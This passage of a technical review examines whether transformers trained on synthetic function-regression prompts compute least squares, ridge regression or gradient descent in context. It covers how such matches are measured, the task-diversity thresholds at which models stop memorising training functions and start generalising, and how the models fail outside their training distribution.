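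The implicit linear weight difference compares the functions that two learners infer from a context. As in Panwar and colleagues' test, the researcher gives the model many queries xᵢ after the same examples and finds the weights that best reproduce its predictions ŷᵢ:

ŵ_A = the w that minimises Σ (ŷᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

ILWD(A₁, A₂) = E‖ŵ_A₁ − ŵ_A₂‖²

When an algorithm computes weights, as ridge regression does, the researchers use those weights directly. The weights fitted to a transformer's predictions only summarise those predictions, and the network does not necessarily contain them.

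The prediction difference and the weight difference are closely related, so agreement on both does not provide two independent pieces of evidence. If both predictors are linear and the query's entries are independent and standard normal, the average of ((w₁ − w₂)·x)² equals ‖w₁ − w₂‖², and the two measures give the same number. They differ when the model's predictions are not linear in the query, because the prediction difference includes the nonlinear part and the weight difference does not.

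Akyürek and colleagues divide the prediction difference by the number of input dimensions, d. On this scale, a model that always predicts zero differs from least squares by k/d after k examples, for k up to d. With four examples and eight-dimensional inputs, the difference is 0.5.

### Least squares without noise, ridge regression with it

Their main experiments followed those of Garg and colleagues on noiseless linear functions, but with 8 inputs instead of 20. The network had 16 layers, 4 attention heads per layer and vectors of 512 numbers. The researchers chose this size because it gave the lowest validation loss, which amounts to choosing the network closest to the Bayes predictor.

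For almost any number of examples, the network differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures. With fewer than 8 examples, it consistently followed the solution with the smallest weights. It agreed much less well with nearest neighbours, one gradient step on the whole context, and one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time.

A difference below 0.01 doesn't exclude ridge regression with a small penalty, because its predictions differ from those of least squares by much less than that. Akyürek and colleagues measured the differences more finely in a second experiment. They added normal noise of variance σ² to the outputs and drew the weights with variance τ², which made ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ² the Bayes predictor. They tried five settings and compared the transformer with least squares and four ridge penalties. The table gives the normalised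 prediction difference, multiplied by 100,000 and averaged over contexts with too few examples to determine the weights.

| Candidate | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.3 | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | 3.3 | 68.1 |
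| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | 6.1 |

The Bayes-optimal penalty is the best match in every setting, and the next-best penalty is about 3 to 14 times further away. The last three settings differ only in how widely the true weights vary, yet the best-matching penalty changes from 1/9 to 1/4 to 4/9. The transformer's predictions therefore depend on the spread of the weights as well as on the noise.

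This result is strong evidence about the predictions, but successful training would produce the same result under any mechanism. The noise and the spread of the weights were properties of the training data, so the result does not show that a network can estimate them from its context. The only candidate penalties were the five optimal values, so the true best fit could lie between them, though probably not far from the optimum, given how small the remaining differences are.

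### How the closest match changes with depth

Smaller networks can't always reach the optimum, so their matches are more informative. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on noiseless data, tuning the other settings for each depth. Least squares is the Bayes predictor for this data, and networks with 8 or more layers matched it. Networks with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, although the data contained no noise to justify a penalty. A network with 1 layer was closest to a single gradient step, but the researchers note that this match was poor in absolute terms.

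The comparison included only nine candidates: least squares, ridge regression with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, two versions of nearest neighbours, a single gradient step with two step sizes, and a single pass through the examples with two step sizes. For k examples with 8 inputs each, the single gradient step with the lowest average error has a step size of 1/(2(k + 9)). This is between 0.03 and 0.05 for contexts of 1 to 7 examples, but the researchers tried only 0.01 and 0.02. A better-tuned step might have matched the one-layer network's predictions more closely.

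The list did not include gradient descent with several steps, which matters for the networks with 2 to 4 layers. In a direction where the example inputs have a sum of squares s (formally, an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue s), ridge regression recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares weight, and t gradient steps from zero recover a fraction 1 − (1 − 2αs)ᵗ. With a small step size α, both fractions are below 1 and are lowest in the directions where the inputs vary least. A network that took a few gradient steps, or solved the problem incompletely in some other way, could therefore look like ridge regression.

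Akyürek and colleagues describe the changes with depth as "algorithmic phase transitions". However, each phase is defined only by which candidate algorithm is nearest to the network's predictions, and the nearest candidate can change abruptly even if the predictions change smoothly. In a further experiment with 1 to 20 inputs, they counted a network as having reached least squares once it was closer to least squares than to ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1. These two candidates make very similar predictions, so a slight improvement can change how a network is classified. The results show that shallower networks depart from the optimum in a direction that resembles shrinking the weights, but they are weaker evidence that the networks switch from one algorithm to another.

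### Choosing contexts that separate two algorithms

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of context. Suppose that the candidates are least squares and one gradient step from zero weights. The step has size 0.5 and descends half the squared error, ½(y − w·x)², so after one example it gives the weights 0.5·y·x. (In the formula given earlier for gradient descent, which uses the full squared error, this corresponds to α = 0.25.)

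For the context x = (1, 1), again with output 1, least squares gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). The gradient step gives 0.5 · 1 · (1, 1), which is also (0.5, 0.5). The two methods predict the same output for every query, so further queries with this context could not distinguish them.

If x = (2, 0) and the output is 4, least squares gives the weights (2, 0), while the gradient step gives 0.5 · 4 · (2, 0) = (4, 0). For the query (1, 0), least squares predicts 2 and the gradient step predicts 4. For the query (0, 1), both predict 0, so that query can't distinguish the two methods.

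With a single example, least squares gives the weights y·x/|x|², and a gradient step of size η gives η·y·x. For a nonzero output, these are equal only if |x|² = 1/η, which is 2 when η = 1/2. The two algorithms then give the same weights for the input (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, but different weights for (2, 0), whose squared length is 4. If a researcher built every two-dimensional input from the entries 1 and −1, all of them would have a squared length of 2. The two algorithms would then make the same predictions after one example, and the researcher could not tell them apart with any number of such prompts.

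Some measures of agreement can miss differences between a model's predictions and an algorithm's. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compare fitted weights by cosine similarity, which depends only on their direction. The weights (2, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, although one set of predictions is twice the other. Fu and colleagues report that measuring distance instead led to the same observations in their experiments, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

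Golan and colleagues use the term "controversial stimuli" for inputs on which candidate models clearly disagree. To construct one, they started from an image of random noise and changed it gradually until one model classified it as a 7 and not a 3, and another as a 3 and not a 7. They asked 30 people to judge 720 such images. A person's answer can't agree with both models, so it must count against at least one of them. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* similarly recommends simulating the candidates before running an experiment, and trying to design a better experiment if their behaviour does not differ. Simulating learning algorithms such as least squares takes little compute, so researchers can search millions of contexts for disagreements before running the transformer.

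Such a search has to limit the length of the example input, because the gap between least squares and the gradient step grows without bound as that length increases. An unrestricted search would end up with enormous inputs unlike any the transformer has seen, and the transformer's answers to them might be poor evidence of what it does on ordinary prompts. The input (2, 0) is a better choice because, if the entries are standard normal, about one input in seven is at least that long.

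If the transformer predicts 2 in the second context, that rules out this gradient step but is consistent with least squares and every other procedure that gives 2. If it predicts 3, that rules out both candidates.

### The candidates and the test prompts

The true algorithm may not be among the candidates tested. Golan and colleagues compared nine models with human answers on handwritten digits. The model that fitted best classifies an image by how well it could have generated it, but none of the nine fully explained the human answers. Adding a candidate can also change which one fits best. When Fu and colleagues compared transformers with both gradient descent and Newton's method, Newton's method fitted better. A related method gave a similar match, so they claim only that the transformer approximates some method of that general type.

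A candidate algorithm with adjustable settings has an advantage in these comparisons. Fu and colleagues, for instance, choose the number of steps that makes an algorithm most similar to the transformer. *Ten simple rules* warns that the candidate with the most free parameters will almost always fit best on the data used to set them, and suggests comparing candidates on separate data where possible. Separate data is easy to get with constructed functions, since the researcher can generate as many prompts as needed, but it does not remove the whole problem. Gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to least squares as the number of steps grows, so a researcher who leaves that number open can make it match least squares as closely as desired. The match is then informative only if the researcher also asks whether the network could plausibly carry out that many steps.

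The match also depends on the distribution of test prompts. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained transformers on functions of the form ax + b, with a, b and x drawn from a standard normal distribution. On new functions from the same distribution, a 12-layer network had an average squared error that rounded to zero, as least squares would. Its error rose to 2.9 when a and b were drawn with a standard deviation of 5, and to 73.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Least squares has no error at any of these scales, and a nearest-neighbour method that averages three examples had an error of only 4.0 at a standard deviation of 10.

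Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not use linear regression. This follows if "linear regression" means a procedure that works at every scale. But the errors alone can't rule out that the network runs an approximate version that breaks down when the numbers get large. The errors do show that a claim of agreement with least squares must state the range of functions and inputs on which it holds.

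### What an average can hide

A prediction difference of 0.01 (before dividing by d) could mean that the model is off by 0.1 on every prompt, or that it matches the algorithm exactly on 99 prompts out of 100 and is off by 1 on the other. The second pattern would suggest that the model does something else on a particular kind of prompt. The average over all prompts is the same in both cases, so it helps to report the differences separately for each context length, as Akyürek and colleagues did in their noiseless comparison, and to look at the largest ones.

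A transformer's predictions can differ systematically from an algorithm's even when the average difference is tiny. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested transformers on noiseless problems with 20 examples and 5 inputs, where the data determine the weights completely. The error of the deepest networks levelled off at about 10⁻⁸, which would look like perfect agreement on most plots, and differed very little between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic, at an error almost a million times smaller. Liu and colleagues note that earlier comparisons missed this gap because they used noisy data or too few examples, and compared the networks with Bayes-optimal predictions.

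The gap also widened when Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs by 10. The squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸. Least squares and gradient descent from zero make predictions in proportion to the outputs, so their squared errors should grow by a factor of only about 100. The researchers infer that transformers are not learning standard numerical algorithms, which is right if they mean exact versions that work at any scale. But they also found that transformers are bad at precise multiplication, and if a network followed the steps of gradient descent with imprecise multiplications, its error would level off too.

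Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformer differed systematically from least squares, even though it had matched least squares on both of their measures. For a fixed context, the predictions of least squares are a linear function of the query, so they measured how much of the variation in the transformer's predictions such a function could explain. With few examples the linear fit was imperfect, and it improved only gradually as the context grew. They concluded that the functions the transformer infers are not purely linear.

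Neither measure is well suited to detecting this. The weight difference discards the nonlinear part of the model's predictions by design. The prediction difference includes it but is measured on an absolute scale, and predictions are small when there are few examples. After one example with 8 input values, the weights that least squares infers have an average squared length of 1, compared with 8 for the true weights. A nonlinear part can therefore be large relative to the predictions and still add little to the prediction difference.

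## Does the model work out a new function or recall one from training?

The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues matched to ridge regression were trained with a newly drawn function in every prompt, so their training rewarded a method that works for any linear function. Language models train on text with an unknown mixture of tasks, and Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. Researchers study this question by training a small model on a fixed list of functions and then testing it on functions not on the list.

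### A memorising and a generalising predictor

Suppose a researcher draws a list of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from a standard normal distribution. Each training prompt uses one vector from the list, with new inputs and with normal noise of variance σ² in the outputs. Two Bayes predictors are then relevant, and both estimate weights ŵ from the examples.

The memorising predictor assumes that the function is on the list. For each listed vector wᵢ it computes the total squared error on the examples, Sᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)², and then averages the vectors, giving far more weight to those that fit well:

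ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Sₗ/2σ²)

The generalising predictor assumes that the weights could be any draw from the normal distribution. It is ridge regression with penalty σ²:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

For example, suppose the functions have one input, the list contains only the weights 1 and 3, and the noise has variance 0.25. The query is 1, so the right answer equals the true weight.

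| True weight | Example | Memorising prediction | Generalising prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (on the list) | 1 → 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| −1 (not on the list) | 1 → −1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

If the prompt contains the second example ten times, the generalising predictor moves to −0.98, while the memorising predictor stays at 1.0, the closest weight on its list. Both predictors use the context. Recalling a function still requires the examples, because the memorising predictor uses them to find the right entry on its list.

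### How many training functions are enough?

Raventós and colleagues ran this test on functions of 8 inputs, with up to 16 examples per prompt and noise of variance 0.25. They trained 8-layer transformers on lists of different lengths, using 128 million prompts for each.

With up to about 64 functions on the list, the transformer's error was close to the memorising predictor's. The transformer was nearly optimal on the listed functions and poor on new ones. With longer lists, it did much better than the memorising predictor on new functions, and eventually did about as well as ridge regression.

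The error on new functions changed smoothly with the length of the list, so the researchers located a threshold by increasing the number of training prompts up to fourfold without adding functions. The extra training made the model's predictions less like those of ridge regression for lists of 1,024 to 16,384 functions, and more like them for lists of 32,768 or more. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training on the same functions makes the model worse at learning new ones.

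Raventós and colleagues call the transformer above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the Bayes predictor for its training distribution, which is the memorising predictor. It is still close to the Bayes predictor for the normal distribution that supplied the list, so a Bayesian description with a different prior could still fit its predictions. The result shows that researchers can't determine which prior to assume from the training distribution alone.

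This match with ridge regression is more informative than the one in Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, where ridge regression had the lowest possible training error. Here the memorising predictor has the lowest training error, but the transformer resembles ridge regression instead and has a higher training error as a result.

One possible explanation is that the network can't store thousands of vectors precisely and works from a blurred list. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each listed vector in the memorising predictor with a normal distribution centred on it, and choosing the width that worked best on new functions. The transformer still did better, which counts against this kind of blurring. Too little training is another possible explanation. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, and it stayed there when they trained the model four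 times as long.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ functions with 8 inputs to 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible weights grows much faster, exponentially with the number of inputs. Weight decay, a training penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Adding layers to the smaller transformer raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more functions.

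### Functions from a region left out of training

The new functions in these experiments came from the same normal distribution as the listed ones, so the training list had gaps but did not leave out any whole region. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) excluded whole regions from training in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They used linear functions of 10 inputs with weight vectors of length 1, so the vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. In training they drew vectors only from a cap, the part of the sphere within a certain angle of a fixed direction. A 90° cap is half the sphere and a 180° cap is all of it. They trained 12 models on caps from 15° to 180°, drawing a new function for each prompt, and tested each model on narrow bands all over the sphere.

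Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps had low and nearly equal error in every band, including at the opposite pole, which is 60° from the nearest training function for a 120° cap. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the outputs moved the transition to about 135°.

Goddard and colleagues stress that the models generalise to the entire sphere from only a subset of it, but the subset is large. In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere. That coverage can't fully explain the result, because the transition was also near 120° in 3 dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. It also stayed near 120° in models with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

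The Bayes predictor for a cap gives no weight to functions outside it, so after many examples of a function at the opposite pole, its best estimate is a function near the edge of the cap. Models trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this at the opposite pole, although those trained on caps below 120° were still far from accurate. With few examples, models trained on caps of up to about 90° predicted functions inside their cap better than least squares did, because they could rule out most of the sphere in advance. Models trained on the widest caps did about as well as least squares, except that their error never reached zero.

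To see how the number of functions interacts with their spread, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on lists of 4 to 2,048 functions drawn from caps of different sizes. Models trained on short lists failed on new functions even inside the cap. Those trained on long lists succeeded only inside the cap when it was narrow, but over the whole sphere when it was wide. Task diversity therefore includes at least the number of functions and their spread, so counting functions measures only part of it. The transition angle also depends on the problem. It was about 135° in a classification task and about 60° or 135° for small nonlinear networks, depending on how the researchers drew the weights.

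### Choosing among known families

When training mixes several families of functions, a model can recognise which family a function belongs to even if it has never seen that function. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on two such families make almost exactly the same predictions as the Bayes average of the two. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested transformers on functions that belong to neither training family.

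One study trained a transformer on an equal mix of dense linear functions, in which all 20 weights are nonzero, and sparse ones, with only 2 nonzero weights. After 16 in-context examples, it did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. Its predictions were nearly identical to the sparse-only model's on very sparse functions and to the dense-only model's on very dense ones. On functions with about 4 nonzero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two models.

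An exact Bayes average would not give these intermediate predictions. It would put all its probability on the dense family, because no function with 2 nonzero weights fits 16 noiseless examples of a function with 4. The transformer seems to allow some misfit and to treat a slightly less sparse function as partly sparse.

The intermediate predictions suggested that the model might be able to combine function families in general. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves of one input, then gave it examples of weighted sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially, although it could fit either one alone.

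Their last test varied how rare a function was in training. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency above 5 or below 0.01. The model predicted well at some uncommon frequencies but failed at rarer ones. The researchers conclude that its abilities depend on how well the training data cover the space of functions, and they say they don't address the mechanism.

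### Functions from outside every training class

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, describe more specifically what transformers do on unfamiliar functions. They trained separate transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and two-layer neural networks, and tested each on all three classes. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a model from that transformer's training class, such as a linear function, to the examples in the prompt.

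On an unfamiliar class of functions, the transformer's error came close to that of the fitted model once the prompt was long enough. The transformer trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic data as a fitted linear function. Both did badly because an input drawn from a standard normal distribution is uncorrelated with its own square. The error of the linear and quadratic transformers on unfamiliar classes also peaked at 20 examples, the number of inputs to each function. Least squares has the same kind of peak when the data don't fit its assumptions. This unusual shared pattern is better evidence of similar predictions than a shared low error would be.

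According to the abstract, in-context learning "operates by selecting a function within the pretraining hypothesis space" and optimising it by gradient descent. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024), the researchers wrote only that performance "resembles" such a process. The earlier wording is closer to the evidence because the experiments compare average errors, and two methods can have the same average error while making different predictions. Even if the predictions were identical, a method other than gradient descent could have produced them.

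Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes and tested it on four unfamiliar ones, such as cubic functions. Its error was close to that of whichever specialist did best, so they concluded that it selects the most suitable training class. But the earlier version reports that the specialist trained on neural networks did best on all four. A transformer that always used its neural-network solution on unfamiliar data would give the same result. To show selection, the test would also need unfamiliar functions on which specialists other than the neural-network one do best.

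They support their account with a theorem about training data made up of several clusters of linear functions. The Bayes predictor for such data is a weighted average with one term per cluster. They prove that, under certain conditions, one cluster gains weight relative to another if its central function has a lower error on the examples. This holds for examples from any function, including ones outside every cluster. The theorem describes the Bayes predictor, so it applies to a trained transformer only to the extent that the transformer approximates that predictor.

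Wang and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to a million linear functions, far above the threshold, and found no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks. This result is compatible with the threshold, which is about new linear functions, although Wang and colleagues present it as a refutation of Raventós and colleagues. A transformer trained on a long enough list of linear functions learns to predict other linear functions, but that training doesn't reward it for predicting quadratic ones.

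They obtained a similar result with labels that the model had never seen. A transformer had to estimate a linear function of the input and then give the same label as an earlier example with a similar value. When training included enough different labels, the model could also use new ones. When the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, a greater variety of labels no longer helped. Correct use of an invented label such as "foo" may therefore show only that a model can copy the label of a similar example, not that it has learned a new rule for deciding which examples are similar.

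A test on Llama-3-8B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, is harder to interpret. The researchers sorted tokens into ten classes by applying random weights to 30 of the 4,096 numbers in each token's embedding. With up to 1,000 examples, the model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from random guessing, but it did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same pair. The researchers trained a small transformer to do the classification task to show that it can be learned, but that model's embeddings had only 20 numbers. Llama-3-8B may have failed because the rule was new, or because it cannot easily use 30 particular numbers out of thousands.

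### What would distinguish selection from learning?

A transformer that fails on quadratic functions may still be learning. Least squares on the raw inputs, a standard learning algorithm, fails on them too. Every learner chooses from some set of functions, and learning a linear function means choosing a weight vector from all possible ones. It is therefore more useful to find out how large a set the transformer chooses from. For a model trained on a list of linear functions, the error on long prompts would distinguish three cases.

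| Test function | Chooses from the training list | Fits any linear function | Fits functions of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, but not on the list | Error levels off at the closest listed function | Error falls to the noise level | Error falls to the noise level |
| Quadratic | Error levels off | Error levels off at the best linear fit | Error keeps falling |

The prompts have to be long because all three kinds of learner make large errors when they have few examples. The test functions also have to be far from the training functions, because when the training functions are close together, the one nearest to the test function may be nearly right.

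By this standard, transformers trained on a short list of functions choose from that list, while those that Raventós and colleagues trained on lists above the threshold can fit linear functions they have never seen. Wang and colleagues found no sign that training on linear functions teaches a transformer to fit other classes. However, a transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on a richer class, neural networks, could learn linear functions without having trained on them. Such networks can approximate linear functions.

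### Why generalisation can appear and later fade

The memorising predictor has the lowest training error, so it is puzzling that training on a finite list ever produces anything else. Raventós and colleagues also found that models below the threshold first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. With longer lists, this reversal came later in training.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both observations with a trade-off between error and complexity. They borrow from rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible response to a task under certain limits. In their account, the prediction for a prompt s is a weighted average of the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G:

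prediction = p·M(s) + (1 − p)·G(s), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is G's average error on the training data minus M's. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of M and G. The researchers estimate each one by compressing the predictor's program together with any data it needs and counting the bits. M must store the whole list of functions, so K_M grows with the list, while G's ridge regression program stays the same.

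Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler generalising predictor gets most of the weight. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, so evidence for it builds up and eventually outweighs its complexity. The model then gets worse at new functions. A longer list delays this by making M more complex and by making the two predictors more alike on the training data, which shrinks ΔL. If the list is long enough, the model doesn't reach this point in any practical amount of training, and generalisation appears permanent.

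Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three problems: linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model sees coloured balls drawn from one of several urns and predicts the next colour. They trained transformers on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks and recorded the models' predictions throughout training. They repeated this under many conditions, varying network width, prompt length and the number of dimensions. For each condition, they fitted only the three parameters α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of list length and training time, and kept the rest to check the fit.

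The formula fits the transformers' predictions very well, accounting for 97% of their variation on average in linear regression. This figure somewhat overstates the fit, because M and G often predict nearly the same thing, and then any weighted average of them fits well. A stricter check measures where the transformer's predictions lie between those of the two predictors, from 0 at G to 1 at M. The correlation between this measure and the formula's weight p was 0.99 for regression and the urns and 0.98 for classification.

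The formula also predicts that the crossover time grows faster than the length of the list. In the urn task, where the longest run took 10 million steps, the observed times followed the predicted curve except for the two longest lists. With a constant learning rate, some models stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it, which contradicts the formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs but not others.

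The formula also applies only after an initial period of training, because an untrained network resembles neither predictor. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply their estimate of the generalising predictor's complexity by five to get a good fit. They fitted and checked the formula only on prompts from the training tasks. Some problems may also need more than two predictors. Some of the same researchers had earlier identified four for a task with Markov chains.

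Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the finding that, above the threshold, further training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. In their experiments with 256 and 512 regression functions, the models kept approaching ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor faster. They call this a refutation, but it agrees with the results of Raventós and colleagues, who measured only the distance to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also used far fewer functions than 16,384, which was still below the original threshold. However, they used less noise and a smaller network, so their threshold may have been lower too. It remains unknown whether a model trained on far more functions than the threshold would eventually memorise them.

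### What the fit says about mechanism

Wurgaft and colleagues say that they do not explain how a transformer weights the two solutions when it makes a prediction, or how training produces the trade-off. They fitted the formula without looking at the network's weights. Their claim is about how a network's list of tasks and the length of its training determine its predictions.

The fit is strong evidence for that claim. But a network whose predictions lie between those of M and G need not compute either. It could add the outputs of two separate circuits, or use a single procedure that depends partly on stored functions. The complexity term does not distinguish between these possibilities because it measures the length of a computer program, not the complexity of a solution inside a transformer, as the researchers acknowledge.

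Behavioural tests could still narrow the options. In the formula, p depends on the list and the training time but not on the prompt. A Bayes predictor that allowed for functions both on and off the list would instead update p with every example, as Panwar and colleagues' average does for two families. On a new function far from everything on the list, its weight on M would fall towards zero as the prompt grew longer, while the formula's would stay the same. The two accounts therefore make different predictions for long prompts with new functions, and the formula was not fitted to data from such prompts.

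## What do failures outside the training distribution show?

Given enough noiseless examples of a linear function, a model that computed least squares exactly would predict correctly for inputs of any size and in any direction, whatever its training prompts looked like. If a model fails on any such prompt, it doesn't compute least squares exactly.

This argument is valid, but it only refutes claims that cover the prompts on which the model failed. A failure on prompts unlike those in training refutes the claim that the transformer runs least squares, since that claim covers every prompt, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the transformer runs least squares on prompts like those in training.

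Suppose that every training input has two entries and the second is always zero. Least squares on both entries and least squares on the first entry alone then make the same predictions throughout training, so training cannot favour either method. Given the example (0, 1) → 3 and the query (0, 2), however, least squares on both entries predicts 6, while least squares on the first entry alone predicts 0. A transformer that predicts 0 could still be using least squares on the first entry, but one that predicts 2.5 is using neither method.

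### Training on half of the space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran a 20-dimensional version of this test in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They used the same network design and curriculum as Garg and colleagues, with noiseless outputs and up to 40 examples. They chose a random 10-dimensional subspace A and projected every training input onto it, but let the weight vector point in any direction. They then tested the transformer on inputs from A, from its orthogonal complement B (the 10 dimensions at right angles to A), and from the whole space.

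The transformer predicted well on A and much worse on B and on the whole space. Training for two or three times as many steps made no appreciable difference. Least squares works on all three, with 10 examples on either subspace and 20 on the whole space.

The failure on B gives clearer evidence than the other failure. Least squares predictions depend on the inputs only through their dot products with one another. Some rotation carries A onto B, and rotations preserve dot products. Because the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the average error of least squares must be the same on B as on A. The same is true of ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and nearest neighbours, so the failure on B rules out all four as descriptions of what the whole network does on every prompt.

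Testing on the whole space changes the scale of the inputs as well as their directions. Their squared length averages 20, compared with 10 in training, and the variance of the outputs also doubles. Some of the failure may therefore come from scale, which increases error even when the directions appeared in training.

Hill and colleagues suggest that Garg and colleagues' model handled distribution shifts because they occurred within the prompt, between the examples and the query. That can't be the full explanation, because the model also succeeded when the entire prompt was confined to a 10-dimensional subspace. It had trained on all 20 dimensions, so it probably matters more whether training covered the directions used in the test.

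### Does the model just ignore the new directions?

Hill and colleagues also blended the two subspaces. Writing P_A x and P_B x for the parts of an input x that lie in A and B, they used the inputs

t·P_A x + (1 − t)·P_B x, with t between 0 and 1

The inputs resemble those in training at t = 1 and lie entirely in B at t = 0. The transformer's error rose gradually as t fell.

A model should show a gradual rise if it runs least squares on only the part of each input in A, like the learner that used only the first entry. The researchers tested this with a baseline that projects the inputs of the test prompt onto A, keeps the original outputs, and then runs least squares. This baseline makes errors because the outputs also depend on the part of the inputs it discards. At t = 1/2, that part acts like noise with an average variance of 2.5. With 40 examples and 10 weights to estimate, the expected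 squared error is 2.5 × (1 + 10/29), or about 3.4, while least squares on the full inputs has no error.

The transformer's errors did not match this baseline either. Without this comparison, one could still argue that the model had learned least squares but had never learned to use the other ten directions.

A more complicated version of that defence is still possible. The network begins by applying a learned linear map to each input, and the training loss hardly depends on how this map treats directions that no training input contains. The map might scramble those directions rather than delete them, so that an input from B reaches the later layers looking like some unrelated input from A. A sound least-squares procedure in the later layers would then be working from the wrong numbers. We can't tell from the errors alone whether this is happening or the network has no such procedure. In either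 case, the transformer as a whole does not turn every prompt into the least-squares prediction.

### Restricting the weights instead of the inputs

In a second set of experiments, Hill and colleagues let the inputs point in any direction and confined the training weight vectors to A. The transformer again did well on functions from A and badly on functions from B. Hill and colleagues consider the analysis identical to that of the first set, but there is an important difference.

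When the training weights all lie in A, the Bayes predictor for the training distribution is least squares restricted to weights in A. That predictor also fails on functions from B because it can't represent them, so successful training should produce this failure. The failure is evidence against the transformer using ordinary least squares, but not against it using the restricted version.

The results on familiar functions support the same conclusion. Hill and colleagues trained transformers on weights from subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and the error levelled off after about 5, 10 and 15 examples respectively, whereas ordinary least squares needs 20. These transformers had learned to use the restriction on the weights, so they weren't running ordinary least squares even on their training distribution. When the researchers fitted a weight vector to the predictions of a model trained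 this way, the part inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35 and the part outside it only 0.04.

This may also explain why Goddard and colleagues' transformers could learn functions far from those in training. Their training functions came from a limited cap of the sphere, but even a small cap contains weight vectors with components in every direction, whereas a subspace leaves some directions out.

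### A signature of unfamiliar prompts

Hill and colleagues then looked in the network's activations for a sign that a prompt is unfamiliar. For each prompt, they collected the residual-stream vectors at the 41 input positions, just before the final readout turns each vector into a number, and computed their main directions, known as singular vectors. For prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same in every prompt. The researchers call this stable pair a spectral signature. For prompts from B, the activations were spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

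To measure it, they pooled 20 prompts to get two reference directions and recorded how closely the top two directions of other prompts matched them. They fitted a normal distribution to the scores of some prompts from the training subspace, marked the region that should contain 95% of such scores, and counted how many new prompts fell inside it. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

| Transformer trained on | New prompts from A inside the region | New prompts from B inside the region |
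|---|---|---|
| Inputs from A | 94.45% | 19.39% |
| Inputs from the whole space | 91.48% | 92.9% |

The second row is a control. A and B give nearly the same result when the model has trained on both, so the difference in the first row comes from training and not from the choice of subspaces. The 19.39% figure had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points over the repeats.

The predictions also depend mostly on the two directions. In the model trained on A, keeping only the part of the final vectors that lies along these directions preserved 98.5% of the vectors' length and changed the predictions by a mean squared amount of 0.195, compared with an output variance of about 10.

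The researchers report that prompts with a stronger signature had lower error, but they computed this correlation over prompts from A and B together. The two groups differ in both signature strength and error, so a correlation would appear even if signature strength and error were unrelated within each group.

The signature looks promising for detecting unfamiliar prompts, at least in this setting, but it is weak evidence about the learning algorithm. A network that ran a good approximation of least squares on familiar prompts and failed on others would probably also have different activations in the two cases.

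### Errors on familiar prompts

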